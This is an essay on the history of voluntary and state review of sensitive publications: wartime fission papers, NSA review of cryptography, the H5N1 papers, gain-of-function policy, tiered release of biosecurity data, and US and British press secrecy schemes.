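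On 15 June 1940 the *Physical Review* published a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley, reporting that neutrons can turn uranium into a new element, number 93 (neptunium). This was the first step towards making plutonium, but they hadn't seen the connection with fission. Physicists from as far away as Britain protested its publication. At the time, German troops were pursuing what remained of the French army. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, wrote that he would have opposed censorship six months earlier, but now felt the country was essentially on a war footing.

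He was writing to Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin. Breit had proposed a censorship committee at a meeting of the National Research Council, which organised scientific advice for the government. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official account of the bomb project, dates the proposal to April 1940, while Weart puts Breit's initiative around the beginning of June. The mathematician Luther Eisenhart chaired the main committee, which covered all fields of possible military interest, and Breit chaired the subcommittee on uranium.

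In Weart's interview *Gregory Breit* (1975), Breit recalled that he labelled his subcommittee's subject as isotopes to avoid mentioning uranium, and that he left Szilard out because some people were prejudiced against him.

### How the committee handled a paper

The procedure had five steps:

1. An author submitted a paper to a journal in the normal way, and the journal recorded the date of receipt. If the editor doubted whether to print it, he sent a copy to Breit, either directly or through Eisenhart.
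2. Breit usually posted the paper to the other members of his subcommittee, who included Briggs, Pegram, Harold Urey and Eugene Wigner. They advised whether to publish.
3. Breit told the editor the outcome. The arrangement was purely voluntary, so it depended on the editor's cooperation and the author's consent.
4. If the subcommittee advised against publication, a limited number of people working on the subject could still read the paper.
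5. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit.

Louis Turner of Princeton wrote one of the most important papers that physicists withheld. He enclosed a draft for the *Physical Review* with his *Letter to Leo Szilard* (1940), dated 27 May. Turner argued that when uranium-238, the common form of uranium, absorbs neutrons in a reactor, a series of steps should produce a new element, and he predicted that this element would itself undergo fission. The element was plutonium. Weart calls Turner's paper a prescription for the easiest route to an atomic bomb, though Turner did not realise this.

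Szilard replied that his own paper was secret, which implied that an official effort was under way, and persuaded Turner to ask the journal for a delay. Turner agreed before any formal review, although he found it hard to see the principle behind the secrecy when newspapers had just widely publicized related work on uranium.

In July Szilard (1940) told Lawrence that the journal was holding Turner's paper in the public interest, and asked him to guard any evidence that the new element could undergo fission. He added in August that if Berkeley submitted such a finding for publication, officials would probably ask for a delay.

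Berkeley had signs of element 94 within months. *Radioactive Element 94 from deuterons on uranium* (Seaborg, McMillan and colleagues, 1946) appeared with a note saying that the letter was received on 28 January 1941 and "was voluntarily withheld from publication until the end of the war". Glenn Seaborg and McMillan shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1951, so they evidently still received credit despite the five-year delay.

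Within a year the main committee had persuaded 237 journals to cooperate. It succeeded where Szilard had failed because by mid-1940 the war had changed the minds of people like Lawrence, and nobody needed Joliot's agreement any more. The request also came from an established scientific body, through editors whom authors already dealt with. Breit's committee mainly had to persuade Americans, while Szilard had needed four countries to agree at once. Recorded dates don't explain the difference, since Szilard's plan had included them too.

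Smyth congratulated the country's scientists on their complete cooperation, but noted that most physicists soon moved into war work, which left the committee almost no papers to review. The committee's good results after that are therefore weak evidence that volunteers would have stayed quiet for five years if they had been free to continue their own research.

### Whether secrecy misled the German project

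The strongest claim for the scheme concerns graphite. The reactors physicists had in mind needed a moderator, a material that slows neutrons while absorbing almost none of them. Graphite was cheap enough to use in bulk, and in the spring of 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that it absorbed very few neutrons. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure. Fermi lost his temper, but he kept the result secret after Pegram asked him to.

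In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe and a colleague reported that graphite absorbed too many neutrons for use in a reactor. The German project relied instead on heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen, but never got enough heavy water.

American secrecy may have kept Bothe's mistake from being corrected. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's carbon figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Arvin Quist's history of classification, quoted in *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), similarly suggests that German efforts might have gone significantly differently. Soviet scientists did not seriously consider carbon at first either, and the French and British also favoured heavy water, so the figure would have been new to several groups.

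On the rival reading, the Germans rejected graphite because of its cost. Their scientists had recognised that impurities could explain Bothe's result, but army officials judged that making graphite pure enough would cost more than getting heavy water from Norway. If so, the Germans would have learned little from Fermi's figure, though it might have made the expense look more worthwhile.

The two readings differ on whether the people who chose heavy water believed Bothe's figure or merely found the alternative too expensive. If they believed it, Fermi's paper would have given them a strong reason to measure again. Germany's own secrecy may also have hurt it, because Bothe's result was in an internal report, so foreign physicists could not point out the error. Even with a working reactor, Germany would have been a long way from a bomb because, as Mark and Scher observe, an atomic weapon required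 infrastructure as well as discoveries.

The case for withholding the other papers is mixed. Weart lists French, German and Soviet groups that concluded, at about the same time as Szilard, that a reactor was possible with a suitable moderator. Szilard's paper would have given them detailed calculations, but they already had the basic idea. Turner's insight was rarer, but Smyth reports that John Cockcroft suggested investigating plutonium in a letter of 28 December 1940, seven months after Turner's draft. Cockcroft may not have reached the idea independently, because Britain and America had begun to exchange information that year. McMillan and Abelson had also published the first step.

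### What Flerov noticed

The halt in American publication on fission revealed the bomb project to at least one reader, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov. In 1940 the *Physical Review* printed a letter in which he and Konstantin Petrzhak reported that uranium sometimes undergoes fission without being struck by a neutron. Ptak, a bookseller who writes about the history of science, says the letter was of direct interest to hundreds of nuclear physicists. In 1942 Flerov, by then in military service, searched foreign journals for responses. He found none, and saw that the leading American physicists had stopped publishing on fission altogether. He inferred that they were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

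Flerov's letter probably wasn't decisive, since the Soviet government also had reports from spies. But he had noticed that physicists abroad had stopped publishing on fission, which Breit's choice of the word "isotopes" could not have hidden.

The policy was not much of a secret. TIME magazine reported that the National Academy of Sciences and the National Research Council had announced "voluntary censorship" of all American scientific publications. It also reported that atom-smashing research at the University of California had become secret, and that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one. Publishing harmless fission papers regularly might have made the gap in published research less obvious, but few physicists had time to write them.

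### From the committee to the state

The government took over gradually. In June 1940 the new National Defense Research Committee absorbed Briggs's uranium committee, and in November it signed its first uranium contract with Columbia. Physicists increasingly worked for the government, and later under the army's rules, so the voluntary committee had less to do. The voluntary committee still formally existed in June 1945. Breit supervised early work on the bomb but resigned in frustration, partly over security breaches, according to the Nuclear Museum.

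Publishing the withheld papers was harder than Breit's plan had implied. In March 1946 Tate sent 18 withheld letters and articles for publication (APS News, *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published*, 2024). All the authors had agreed, and Tate thought the papers revealed nothing beyond Smyth's account, which the government had released just after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Edward Condon, president of the American Physical Society, supported him but advised him to check, because of what he called "spy scare hysteria".

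Tate therefore consulted Richard Tolman, who had just stepped down as chairman of the bomb project's declassification committee. Tolman replied that such an article belonged to its author, and that neither the author nor the editor was legally required to consult anyone. But he warned that publishing it might violate the Espionage Act and recommended asking the army officer in charge of declassification. Many of the papers, including those on plutonium, appeared in the April issue.

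Szilard had less success publishing his uranium and carbon paper, which he had written before the government began paying for such research. In May 1946 he checked it against the army's declassification guide, itself a secret document, and found nothing that had to stay secret. In August he told Tate that the army had nevertheless asked him not to publish for the time being, mentioning objections from the Patent Office that he did not understand.

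That same month the Atomic Energy Act became law and put much of this information into a legal category called restricted data, which is secret by default no matter who produces it. The government kept the voluntary scheme's review before publication and limited circulation among approved readers, and it still relied on scientists as judges. Urey, for example, had served on Breit's subcommittee and later signed the army's recommendations on what to release. But authors lost the right to refuse, and the government added criminal penalties.

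## Voluntary review before publication in cryptography and biology

Officials relied on prior review in cryptography, the study of making and breaking codes, and in research on dangerous viruses. In prior review, researchers show their work to an outside body before publication so that it can advise or object. Congress passed no law comparable to the Atomic Energy Act for either field. The reviewers could not forbid publication, though the government had other ways to pressure authors.

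### How cryptographers came to accept review

Until the mid-1970s, the US government employed most of the Americans who understood cryptography. Many worked for the National Security Agency (NSA), which deciphers foreign communications and protects the government's own. Then researchers at universities and companies began to invent powerful encryption methods and wanted to publish them.

*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) recounts the first confrontation, which began with a letter in 1977. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society, was about to hold a symposium that included several papers on the new cryptographic methods. Joseph Meyer, a member, wrote to warn that the authors and the institute might face prosecution under the Arms Export Control Act. He gave only his home address but turned out to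 work for the NSA. The institute held the symposium, although faculty advisers presented some graduate students' papers to ensure the universities' legal backing. The government took no action. Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, denied that the agency had tried to suppress research and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own.

Two groups of inventors soon received legally binding secrecy orders. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device by George Davida, a computer scientist there. Six months later the Patent Office told him that he could disclose the device's principles only to federal agents. The office was acting under the Invention Secrecy Act, which covers inventions whose disclosure a defence agency thinks might harm national security. If Davida told anyone else, he risked a $10,000 fine and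 two years in prison. The letter did not include a reason, an end date or a way to appeal. Three engineers in Seattle, including Carl Nicolai, received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler they planned to sell.

Both groups protested, and the press covered their protests widely. The government lifted Davida's order in June 1978 and the Seattle order in October. The publicity was probably decisive, and most inventors under such orders did not get it. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Defending Secrets, Sharing Data*, a 1987 report to Congress, cites a former NSA director's statement that the agency had sponsored 260 secrecy orders over the years and rescinded 62 of them in a single year.

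The NSA also had some influence over research grants. In 1977 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research, agreed to send the NSA proposals on cryptography for comment. The NSF would not accept a recommendation against funding unless the NSA gave reasons. In 1980 Inman objected to proposals by Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest because he thought open publication of the likely results would seriously damage national security. He suggested they talk to the NSA about funding instead.

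The NSF paid for Adleman's work anyway, but it added a condition. He had to report any result that might need classification and delay publication for up to 60 days while officials reviewed it. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Rivest worked, objected to this wording. It thought the condition was unnecessary because it already sent its cryptography results to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment. The two sides agreed on different wording, and Rivest got his grant in September 1981.

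### The 1981 compromise

Inman wanted a law limiting the publication of cryptographic research. According to a summary in The Encryption Compendium, the NSA asked Congress for one, but the request did not fit the aims of either Congress or the Carter administration. After the controversy over the secrecy orders, the agency had also asked the American Council on Education, which represents universities, to form a study group.

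The Public Cryptography Study Group started work in 1980. Its nine members included university administrators, the NSA's general counsel, and mathematicians and computer scientists nominated by professional societies. They first considered a compulsory system, in which the NSA would define cryptography and review every paper on it. They rejected this partly because they felt unable to judge how much secrecy was needed. None had sought a security clearance for the task, so the NSA could not show them its classified evidence. They also thought researchers would cooperate more readily with a voluntary scheme.

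Under the compromise Wallerstein describes, the NSA would consult the professional societies and then choose which topics to cover. It would invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to journals. It would promptly return each manuscript with any changes, deletions or delays it wanted, and explain them as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a five-member committee, two appointed by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither authors nor journals had to take part or comply, so an author could publish even after losing an appeal.

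Davida was the only member of the group to dissent. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to working systems. He also feared that the voluntary scheme would be a first step towards a compulsory one, and that the NSA would use the group's report to argue for controls. His fear of compulsory controls was reasonable at the time. In April 1982 the television programme *Cryptography* (The MacNeil-Lehrer Report, 1982) reported that Inman, by then deputy director of the CIA, had twice told scientists that the government might impose restraint if they did not practise it voluntarily. But in 1987 the NSA still had no statutory power to demand review of independent research.

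By 1982 about 46 papers had gone through the process. The NSA thought that two of them had implications for national security, and it settled both cases with the authors. By 1984 the total was about 200, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. The NSA had challenged nine of them, and the authors changed six and withdrew three.

The NSA objected to under 5 per cent of the papers it reviewed, which suggests that it used its position sparingly. However, the NSA counted the challenges itself, and the count covers only papers that authors chose to submit. Authors may still have submitted most of their papers, since the whole field published fewer than 100 a year in 1982 and the NSA received 200 in about three years, which would be most of the field's output unless it was growing fast. The count also can't show whether the three withdrawn papers were dangerous.

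The NSA was not fully satisfied with voluntary review. It worried that a "blockbuster" paper, one with a radical breakthrough, might still be published because the journal and the agency reviewed manuscripts at the same time.

The practice probably faded because the field grew too large for it. In 1982 cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, and most of them knew each other. By 1987 companies had developed their own expertise, and businesses in America and abroad were finding new uses for encryption. A foreign author had little reason to send the NSA a manuscript, and delaying an American one would do less good if foreigners were publishing similar work.

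The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) concluded that cryptography's voluntary review scheme was unlikely to suit other fields, though the report's panel recommended considering such review wherever the right preconditions existed. That advice was tested in biology thirty years later.

### The H5N1 papers

Editors of leading scientific journals had agreed some years earlier that a paper's potential for harm could be a reason to change or reject it. In practice, this left each editor to decide case by case. The US government also had a panel of outside advisers, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which could recommend how to handle a worrying paper but could not enforce its advice.

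In autumn 2011 the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) read two manuscripts about H5N1, a bird flu virus that often causes severe illness in people. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam had submitted one to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin had submitted the other to *Nature*. Both groups had produced viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a model for flu in humans. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), scientists had not known until then whether H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals.

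In December the board recommended that the journals publish the studies' conclusions, so that the world would know H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals, but omit the details that would allow direct misuse. In Bostrom's terms, it accepted an idea hazard to remove a data hazard. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had funded both studies, agreed. CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* reports that *Science* and *Nature* held the papers back even though the advice was not binding.

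Fouchier and Kawaoka criticised the request but complied. Kawaoka argued publicly that his virus did not kill ferrets and was no more dangerous than the strain behind the fairly mild 2009 pandemic. Flu researchers also called for a voluntary two-month pause in experiments on such viruses. The pause gave governments some time and restrained the research itself as well as its publication.

Redaction depended on sharing the full information with selected scientists, a step described in National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance on publishing mutant*. Health officials in countries where H5N1 circulated had the best claim to it, since they could look for the same mutations in local birds. But there was no system for deciding who qualified, sending them the details and preventing them from sharing those details with others.

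In February 2012 the authors presented unpublished data and clarified their findings at a World Health Organization meeting, then revised both papers. The board met again on 29 and 30 March to question the authors and hear from flu experts, editors and security officials. The agenda included a classified briefing. The board voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 in favour of communicating the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's revised paper after further scientific clarifications.

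The members disagreed mainly about what Fouchier's paper would enable a reader to do. The majority thought the mutations it described did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air between ferrets. The minority thought they did, and that someone could misuse the paper in the near term. They were less worried about Kawaoka's paper because he had used less virulent strains.

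They also disagreed about the benefits. The majority expected the findings to help officials assess which strains to worry about and which vaccines to stockpile, and feared that other countries would see the United States as hiding health information and cooperate less. The minority replied that viruses in nature might evolve differently, so attention to the laboratory mutations could distract from more important ones. They also doubted that existing surveillance could detect a highly transmissible flu virus before it spread.

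Both positions were reasonable, and the split shows how much a review's outcome can depend on its voting rule. If approval had required unanimity, six members would have blocked Fouchier's paper. Even the majority wanted to keep some redaction, saying the paper should not include any additional information that would let someone build a virus with both properties.

The NSABB told reporters that the new information had changed its "risk/benefit calculation", according to MDedge. The lack of a system for sharing the details selectively probably mattered too, because redaction would have kept them from health officials as well as from terrorists. The board's majority and minority agreed that such a system was critically needed, and the board noted that many of the obstacles were legal.

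Dutch officials treated sending Fouchier's manuscript abroad as an export of sensitive technology, for which he needed a licence. He objected, but he applied for one and got it. The Dutch government claimed a legal power over publication that the American board never had, although that power could not apply to Kawaoka's paper, which came from Wisconsin.

### From advice to funding conditions

The experiments were over by the time the board read the manuscripts. The board concluded that officials should identify such problems early in a project rather than when a paper is ready for print. The US government had released a policy for this purpose the day before the board announced its March votes. The policy covered "dual use research of concern", meaning research whose results someone could directly misapply to cause serious harm. This 2012 policy used a list of dangerous agents and types of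 experiment to identify federally funded projects that needed review. The government gave research institutions duties of their own in 2014, issued separate guidance on potential pandemic viruses in 2017, and combined all of these in a single policy in 2024.

Critics say little of this worked. The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) reports that the federal panel responsible for the most dangerous experiments reviewed only a handful of them and allowed almost all of those, and that it never vetted NIH-funded coronavirus experiments at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Like the NSA in the 1980s, the panel could review only the work that was sent to it.

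In May 2025 President Trump signed an order that suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous experiments of this kind and required a new policy. The result, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, replaces all four earlier policies and bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". This is work that could cause significant harm to society and that aims at, achieves or substantially risks any of seven outcomes, such as making a biological agent more harmful or more transmissible. If such an outcome is only a possibility, the government can fund the project after a review.

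The lead researcher must first state in writing whether a proposal falls into either category. If it might, a committee at the researcher's institution helps weigh the risks and benefits and write a plan to reduce the risks. A single national review body then advises the funding agency, within 90 days if practicable, and the agency decides. A funded researcher whose work unexpectedly seems to cross into the banned category must stop and notify officials within 24 hours. Researchers or institutions that break the rules can lose their current funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years.

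The policy contains much less about journals, which "should consider" setting up their own review procedures. An author who takes the money has to follow the plan for reducing risk, which can include telling publishers before submission and managing how researchers share information, although ASPR (2026), the federal health department's preparedness office, says in its summary that the policy is not intended to impede researchers' ability to publish. Adleman accepted a grant on similar terms in 1980. That grant limited the review to 60 days, whereas the 2026 policy sets no general limit on how long such a restriction can last.

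The main change since 2012 is that the government now tries to prevent the most dangerous results from being produced, which leaves less to withhold. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson (2026) reads the policy as banning experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. Wain-Hobson, a longstanding critic of such research, welcomes the ban. A ban also rules out any public health benefit from the results, including those that persuaded 12 of the board's 18 voting members in 2012.

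The policy has limited reach because it works mainly through funding. Institutions with any federal life sciences funding must report relevant work paid for by others, but those without such funding are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar procedures. According to the policy, stopping all such research in the United States would take further legislation.

In late 2026 the new system was still being set up. The U.S. Government policy set a deadline of 18 October for creating the national review body and 17 November for issuing guidance to institutions. Institutions had until mid-January 2027 to form their own committees. The 2025 suspension was to remain in force until agencies had issued their guidance and the review bodies existed.

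### Releasing protein data in tiers

The 2026 policy does not ban purely computational research unless it involves countries, institutions or individuals on a government list of concern. It would therefore not have stopped a project that Microsoft researchers began in late 2023. Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen out orders for genetic code that could produce something harmful. The researchers found that AI protein-design tools could redesign toxins and other dangerous proteins so that they got past this screening.

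The researchers spent ten months working confidentially with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and others to improve the software. They published in *Science* in October 2025, after the improvements were in wide use. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, they also consulted government agencies and policy experts on how much to publish. Some wanted full openness so that others could reproduce and extend the work, while others wanted restraint.

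The team settled on tiered access, which depends on how dangerous the material is and why a reader wants it. Everyone can read the paper. A nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), holds the remaining data and code in tiers ranging from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the most critical software.

Researchers apply to IBBIS for access by giving their identity, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether each applicant is a legitimate scientist doing relevant work. Successful applicants sign an agreement with non-disclosure terms before they receive anything. IBBIS can ease restrictions on material when the risk subsides, and another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the programme permanently.

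This is roughly the mechanism that the NSABB found missing in 2012. It avoids some of the legal difficulty because a private body makes contracts with people who choose to sign them. *Science* accepted the arrangement, and Microsoft believes no leading journal had formally endorsed one like it before. However, Microsoft designed the system, and its account describes the rules but not how the committee has applied them. It is therefore unclear whether the committee refuses so many applicants that others cannot check the work, or approves so many that the system protects little.

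Few authors could afford to endow a nonprofit for a single paper. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes a more general approach for the AI tools themselves, with guidance on risk levels, who counts as a legitimate user and how to verify that. Shared rules could make tiered access cheaper, since each team would not have to develop its own.

### Why some reviews were easier than others

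There were few enough cryptographers that it was practical to ask them all. With H5N1 there were only two papers, but the people with a good reason to read them were spread across the world's health agencies and laboratories. The protein researchers had an easier task, because the findings were most urgently needed by companies that had to update their screening software. The number of legitimate readers therefore matters as well as the number of authors. Reviewers can suppress a paper without knowing who its readers are, but they need to know this to share it selectively.

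Authors had reason to trust the NSA as a reviewer because it understood cryptography better than anyone, but they also had reason to be suspicious because its job included breaking codes. The Office of Technology Assessment saw an inherent conflict between codebreaking and the agency's efforts to develop safeguards for the public. Strong encryption also protects businesses from fraud and sabotage, so a reviewer that cared mainly about reading foreign messages might delay papers that would make the country safer. The study group sensibly addressed this with an appeals committee on which the NSA's appointees were a minority.

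The NSABB had no comparable stake in keeping flu research secret, but it was an American body judging findings that mattered more to other countries than to the United States. IBBIS depends on money from the company whose data it guards. An endowment should give it more independence than yearly payments would.

None of the reviewers had criteria that settled the hard cases. The NSABB favoured publication unless the information could be directly misused to pose a significant near-term risk, or the risks were so great that no benefit could justify them. Its members split two to one when they applied this standard to one manuscript. The NSA promised explanations only as far as feasible, so it might explain little if its reasons were secret.

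A list of agents is clearer, but it misses whatever its writers did not think of. When the government was considering a move away from lists, MITRE (2023), a nonprofit that advises federal agencies, warned that enforcement would become much more subjective, and that some institutions might miss risky projects while others referred everything. The 2026 policy moved away from lists anyway, and in September RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) urged agencies to adopt defined criteria for what counts as dangerous.

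The burden on authors also varied widely. NSA review usually added little delay for cryptographers, because the journal was considering the paper anyway. Fouchier and Kawaoka waited months and had to defend their work in public. Microsoft's researchers held their paper back for longer, but they did so by choice and with the support of a large company.

Under the 2026 policy, a biologist who flags a proposal has to write a risk assessment and may wait another three months for the national review. One who wrongly declares the same proposal harmless avoids both unless someone notices. The national body may audit up to 25 per cent of such declarations a year. Random audits would therefore catch at most about a quarter of the false ones, even if the auditors recognised every one they saw, so deterring the rest depends on the five-year funding ban.

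## Press secrecy by agreement in wartime America and Britain

The scientists who reviewed cryptography and virus papers had to decide most cases without a detailed list of what to withhold. But the US government gave newspaper editors such a list during the Second World War, and a joint committee of officials and editors maintains one in Britain today. Under both systems, editors make the final decision but know beforehand which subjects worry the government.

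### The American code

In December 1941 President Roosevelt put Byron Price, executive news editor of the Associated Press, in charge of a new Office of Censorship. The office had legal power to open letters and stop cables crossing the country's borders. It had no such power over what newspapers printed at home, so Price relied on a Code of Wartime Practices, which he first issued in January 1942.

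TIME reported that Price labelled all of the code's rules "requests". They covered 105 subjects, including the weather, the President's movements, the progress of war production, and the location of minefields and art treasures. The code asked editors to print nothing on these subjects "except when authorized by appropriate authority", and it applied to photographs, maps, readers' letters and advertisements as well as news. Some entries were very specific, such as those on war contracts, which included the exact type of production, the production schedule and the delivery dates.

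The exception for authorised stories gave editors a way to get an item released. A newspaper could ask the navy about a ship, for example, or ask Price's office. Editors could also appeal to that office if they thought a local commander was asking for too much. The Office of Censorship's *Code of wartime practices for American press* (1943) was only 14 pages long, so an editor could check a story against it before printing. Radio stations had their own version, the Office of Censorship's *Code of Wartime Practices for American Broadcasters* (1943), which described each station manager as a "voluntary censor".

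Price could not fine or close a newspaper. His staff could complain to the editor, and he could criticise a violator publicly or refer the case to the Justice Department, which could prosecute under the Espionage Act. Radio stations also needed a federal licence to broadcast.

The government found the Espionage Act hard to use. On 7 June 1942 the Chicago Tribune reported that the navy had known in advance which ships Japan was sending to Midway. A Japanese reader could have concluded that the Americans had broken Japan's naval code. The press code then in force did not clearly cover enemy ships, so the newspaper could argue that it had followed the rules. Later that month the Office of Censorship held back a revised edition of the code, already printed, while Price discussed three points with the Attorney General, apparently because of this case. A grand jury declined to indict anyone. The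 navy had been unwilling to explain the harm to the jurors, because doing so would have confirmed the secret.

Price faced a similar difficulty with the atomic bomb. Breit's committee on fission papers had dealt with the editors of scientific journals, but Price had to tell thousands of people who knew no physics what to leave out. On 28 June 1943 he sent a confidential note to 2,000 daily newspapers, 11,000 weeklies and every radio station, according to the New York Review of Science Fiction (2017). He asked them not to mention atomic energy, atom smashing, heavy water, cyclotrons or any substance on a list that included uranium, thorium and polonium. In the note's opening, quoted by Berger (1984), he presented the request as an extension of the code's clause on secret weapons.

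The note revealed to more than 13,000 newsrooms that the government cared about uranium. Some of the other substances, such as ytterbium and hafnium, may have been listed to make uranium less conspicuous. But the list also included polonium, which the bomb's designers used in its trigger. A disloyal editor could have learned more from the note than from most of the articles it prevented.

The note didn't stop every breach. In 1944 the Cleveland Press described a secret town in New Mexico, the site of the Los Alamos laboratory, and *Astounding Science Fiction* published a story about a uranium bomb. Neither exposed the project, and no newspaper announced the bomb before the government did. Soviet spies learned about the project anyway, because the press code couldn't stop people inside it from passing on its secrets.

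The system ended with the war. TIME reported that the office closed after three years, seven months and 27 days, leaving only the details of how to make an atomic bomb on the secret list. Price advised President Truman to rely on voluntary cooperation again in any future war, and to let only people who disliked censorship practise it.

### The British notices

Britain's system began before the First World War and has continued in peacetime. Its guidelines, long known to editors as D-notices, are now called Defence and Security Media Advisory (DSMA) notices. The committee that issues them has more journalists than officials. The DSMA Committee's *How the system works* lists members from four government departments and seventeen nominated by the media, under a chairman from the Ministry of Defence. Officials can propose a notice, but the committee cannot issue it without the media members'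 consent.

Five standing notices, whose purposes appear in the DSMA Committee's *Standing notices*, cover:

1. military operations, plans and capabilities
2. nuclear and other weapon systems and equipment
3. the operations and methods of special forces, counter-terrorism forces and intelligence agencies
4. sensitive sites and installations
5. people in sensitive posts and their families

A journalist who is unsure about a story can call the committee's secretary, currently a retired army brigadier, or one of his two part-time deputies. The secretary asks the department concerned what harm publication might do, then suggests changes, such as blurring a face. The Ministry of Defence pays him, but he serves both sides of the committee. The DSMA Committee's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes his powers as "None, except those of argument and persuasion". He is not allowed to object to a story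 on the grounds that it would embarrass ministers, or to facts that are already widely available. An editor can reject all his advice, and following it gives no protection from prosecution under the Official Secrets Act.

The secretary usually tries to remove a detail without stopping the story. In 2025 journalists planned an article showing how easily intruders could get into Royal Air Force bases. The editor published it but withheld the names and locations of the airfields and the weak points in their fences, according to the DSMA Committee's *Minutes of a Meeting Held in the Ministry of Defence* (2025). Readers still learned that the bases were poorly protected. However, the same minutes describe a journalist who dropped an article about how intelligence agencies had gathered evidence on two men accused of spying for China.

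The committee publishes a count of requests for advice every six months:

| Period | From media | From officials | From the public | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April–October 2024 | 24 | 22 | 8 | 54 |
| October 2024–April 2025 | 18 | 11 | 11 | 40 |
| April–October 2025 | 21 | 27 | 11 | 59 |
| October 2025–April 2026 | 19 | 17 | 16 | 52 |

All four totals are below the ten-year average of 65 given in the DSMA Committee's *Minutes of a Meeting Held in the Ministry of Defence* (2026). The DSMA Committee (2024) reported 73 requests in the half-year before these four, and the DSMA Committee (2025) called the following winter's 40 requests the second-lowest total in ten years. Journalists across the British media made 82 requests over the two years, or about one every nine days. In the latest period, the DSMA Committee (2026) received 14 requests about the notice system itself and none about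 cyber matters.

These figures could mean that experienced editors know the notices well enough not to ask for advice, or that fewer of them think to ask. The media members were surprised that the latest number was so low. The figures don't show how often editors took the advice.

### When editors did not follow the notices

In 1967 Chapman Pincher reported in the Daily Express that the government routinely examined private cables sent abroad. Prime Minister Harold Wilson accused the newspaper of breaching two D-notices. Pincher had discussed the story with the secretary of the D-notice committee, and the two men disagreed about whether the secretary had clearly said the notices applied. An inquiry under Lord Radcliffe largely cleared the newspaper, but the government rejected its conclusion. Wilson had treated the notices as rules that a prime minister could interpret and enforce, which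 gave editors a reason to doubt that the notices were voluntary.

The Guardian bypassed the system in 2013 when it published its first stories about American and British surveillance without consulting the secretary. The stories drew on documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The newspaper later sought the secretary's advice on other stories. Officials watched it destroy the computers that held its London copies of the documents, but it had other copies abroad and continued to publish through its American office.

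The committee acknowledges that its system is imperfect. It cannot influence foreign newspapers and websites, and some small British publishers have never followed the notices. Departments can also fail to use the system. In the most recent period, one department worried that a documentary about the 2018 Salisbury poisonings would reveal classified decontamination methods, but it thought the matter too sensitive to explain to the secretary. He therefore could not advise on the footage, which turned out to have been online for more than eight years.

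### The court order that hid the Afghan leak

In February 2022 a Ministry of Defence official sent out a spreadsheet that seemed to cover about 150 Afghans who wanted to move to Britain. The file also contained hidden personal details from more than 18,500 other applications, according to AfghanEvac's *The UK Afghan data breach report* (2026). Many of the applicants had worked with British forces. The ministry discovered the leak in August 2023, when part of the data appeared on Facebook, and feared that the Taliban would use the data to find and kill people.

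Journalists soon found out too, and the voluntary system worked at first. At least one followed the notice secretary's advice not to publish. Chamberlain (2023), in *Secretary of State for Defence v Persons Unknown*, says the owners of the Daily Mail and the podcast The News Agents agreed to stay silent after officials explained the danger. The government still wanted a court order because other outlets might get the story.

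It asked for an ordinary injunction. On 1 September 2023 the High Court judge Robin Knowles instead granted a super-injunction, which forbids people to reveal the information or the order's existence. The order bound everyone who knew of it, including publishers who ignored DSMA notices. Under the High Court's *Interim Order* (2023), anyone who disobeyed could be imprisoned, fined or have their assets seized.

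A special notice could not have done this, because it has no legal force and goes to every editor, which would have alerted the whole press that there was something to find. The super-injunction alerted only the people officials served it on. The media did not mention the leak for nearly two years, and the committee's acting chairman, a defence official, said the ministry moved most of those potentially at risk to safety in that time.

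The first outlets had already agreed not to publish, so some of the silence would probably have happened without the order. Because they did not intend to publish, they also did not oppose the government in court, which made the order harder to challenge. Martin Chamberlain, the judge who took over the case, had to ask for an independent lawyer to argue the other side. Several media organisations later joined the case and opposed the order, but the judge heard the most sensitive evidence without them.

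The order meanwhile covered more and more government policy. By May 2024 the government had offered relocation to about 20,000 people at a cost of several billion pounds, according to the High Court's *Ministry of Defence v Global Media and Entertainment Ltd and others* (2025). Chamberlain thought the order was probably protecting those people overall, though it might be endangering some of them, and was probably harming the larger group the government did not plan to relocate. He ruled that the order should end, but the Court of Appeal reinstated it that July in *Ministry of Defence v Global Media and Entertainment Limited* (2024).

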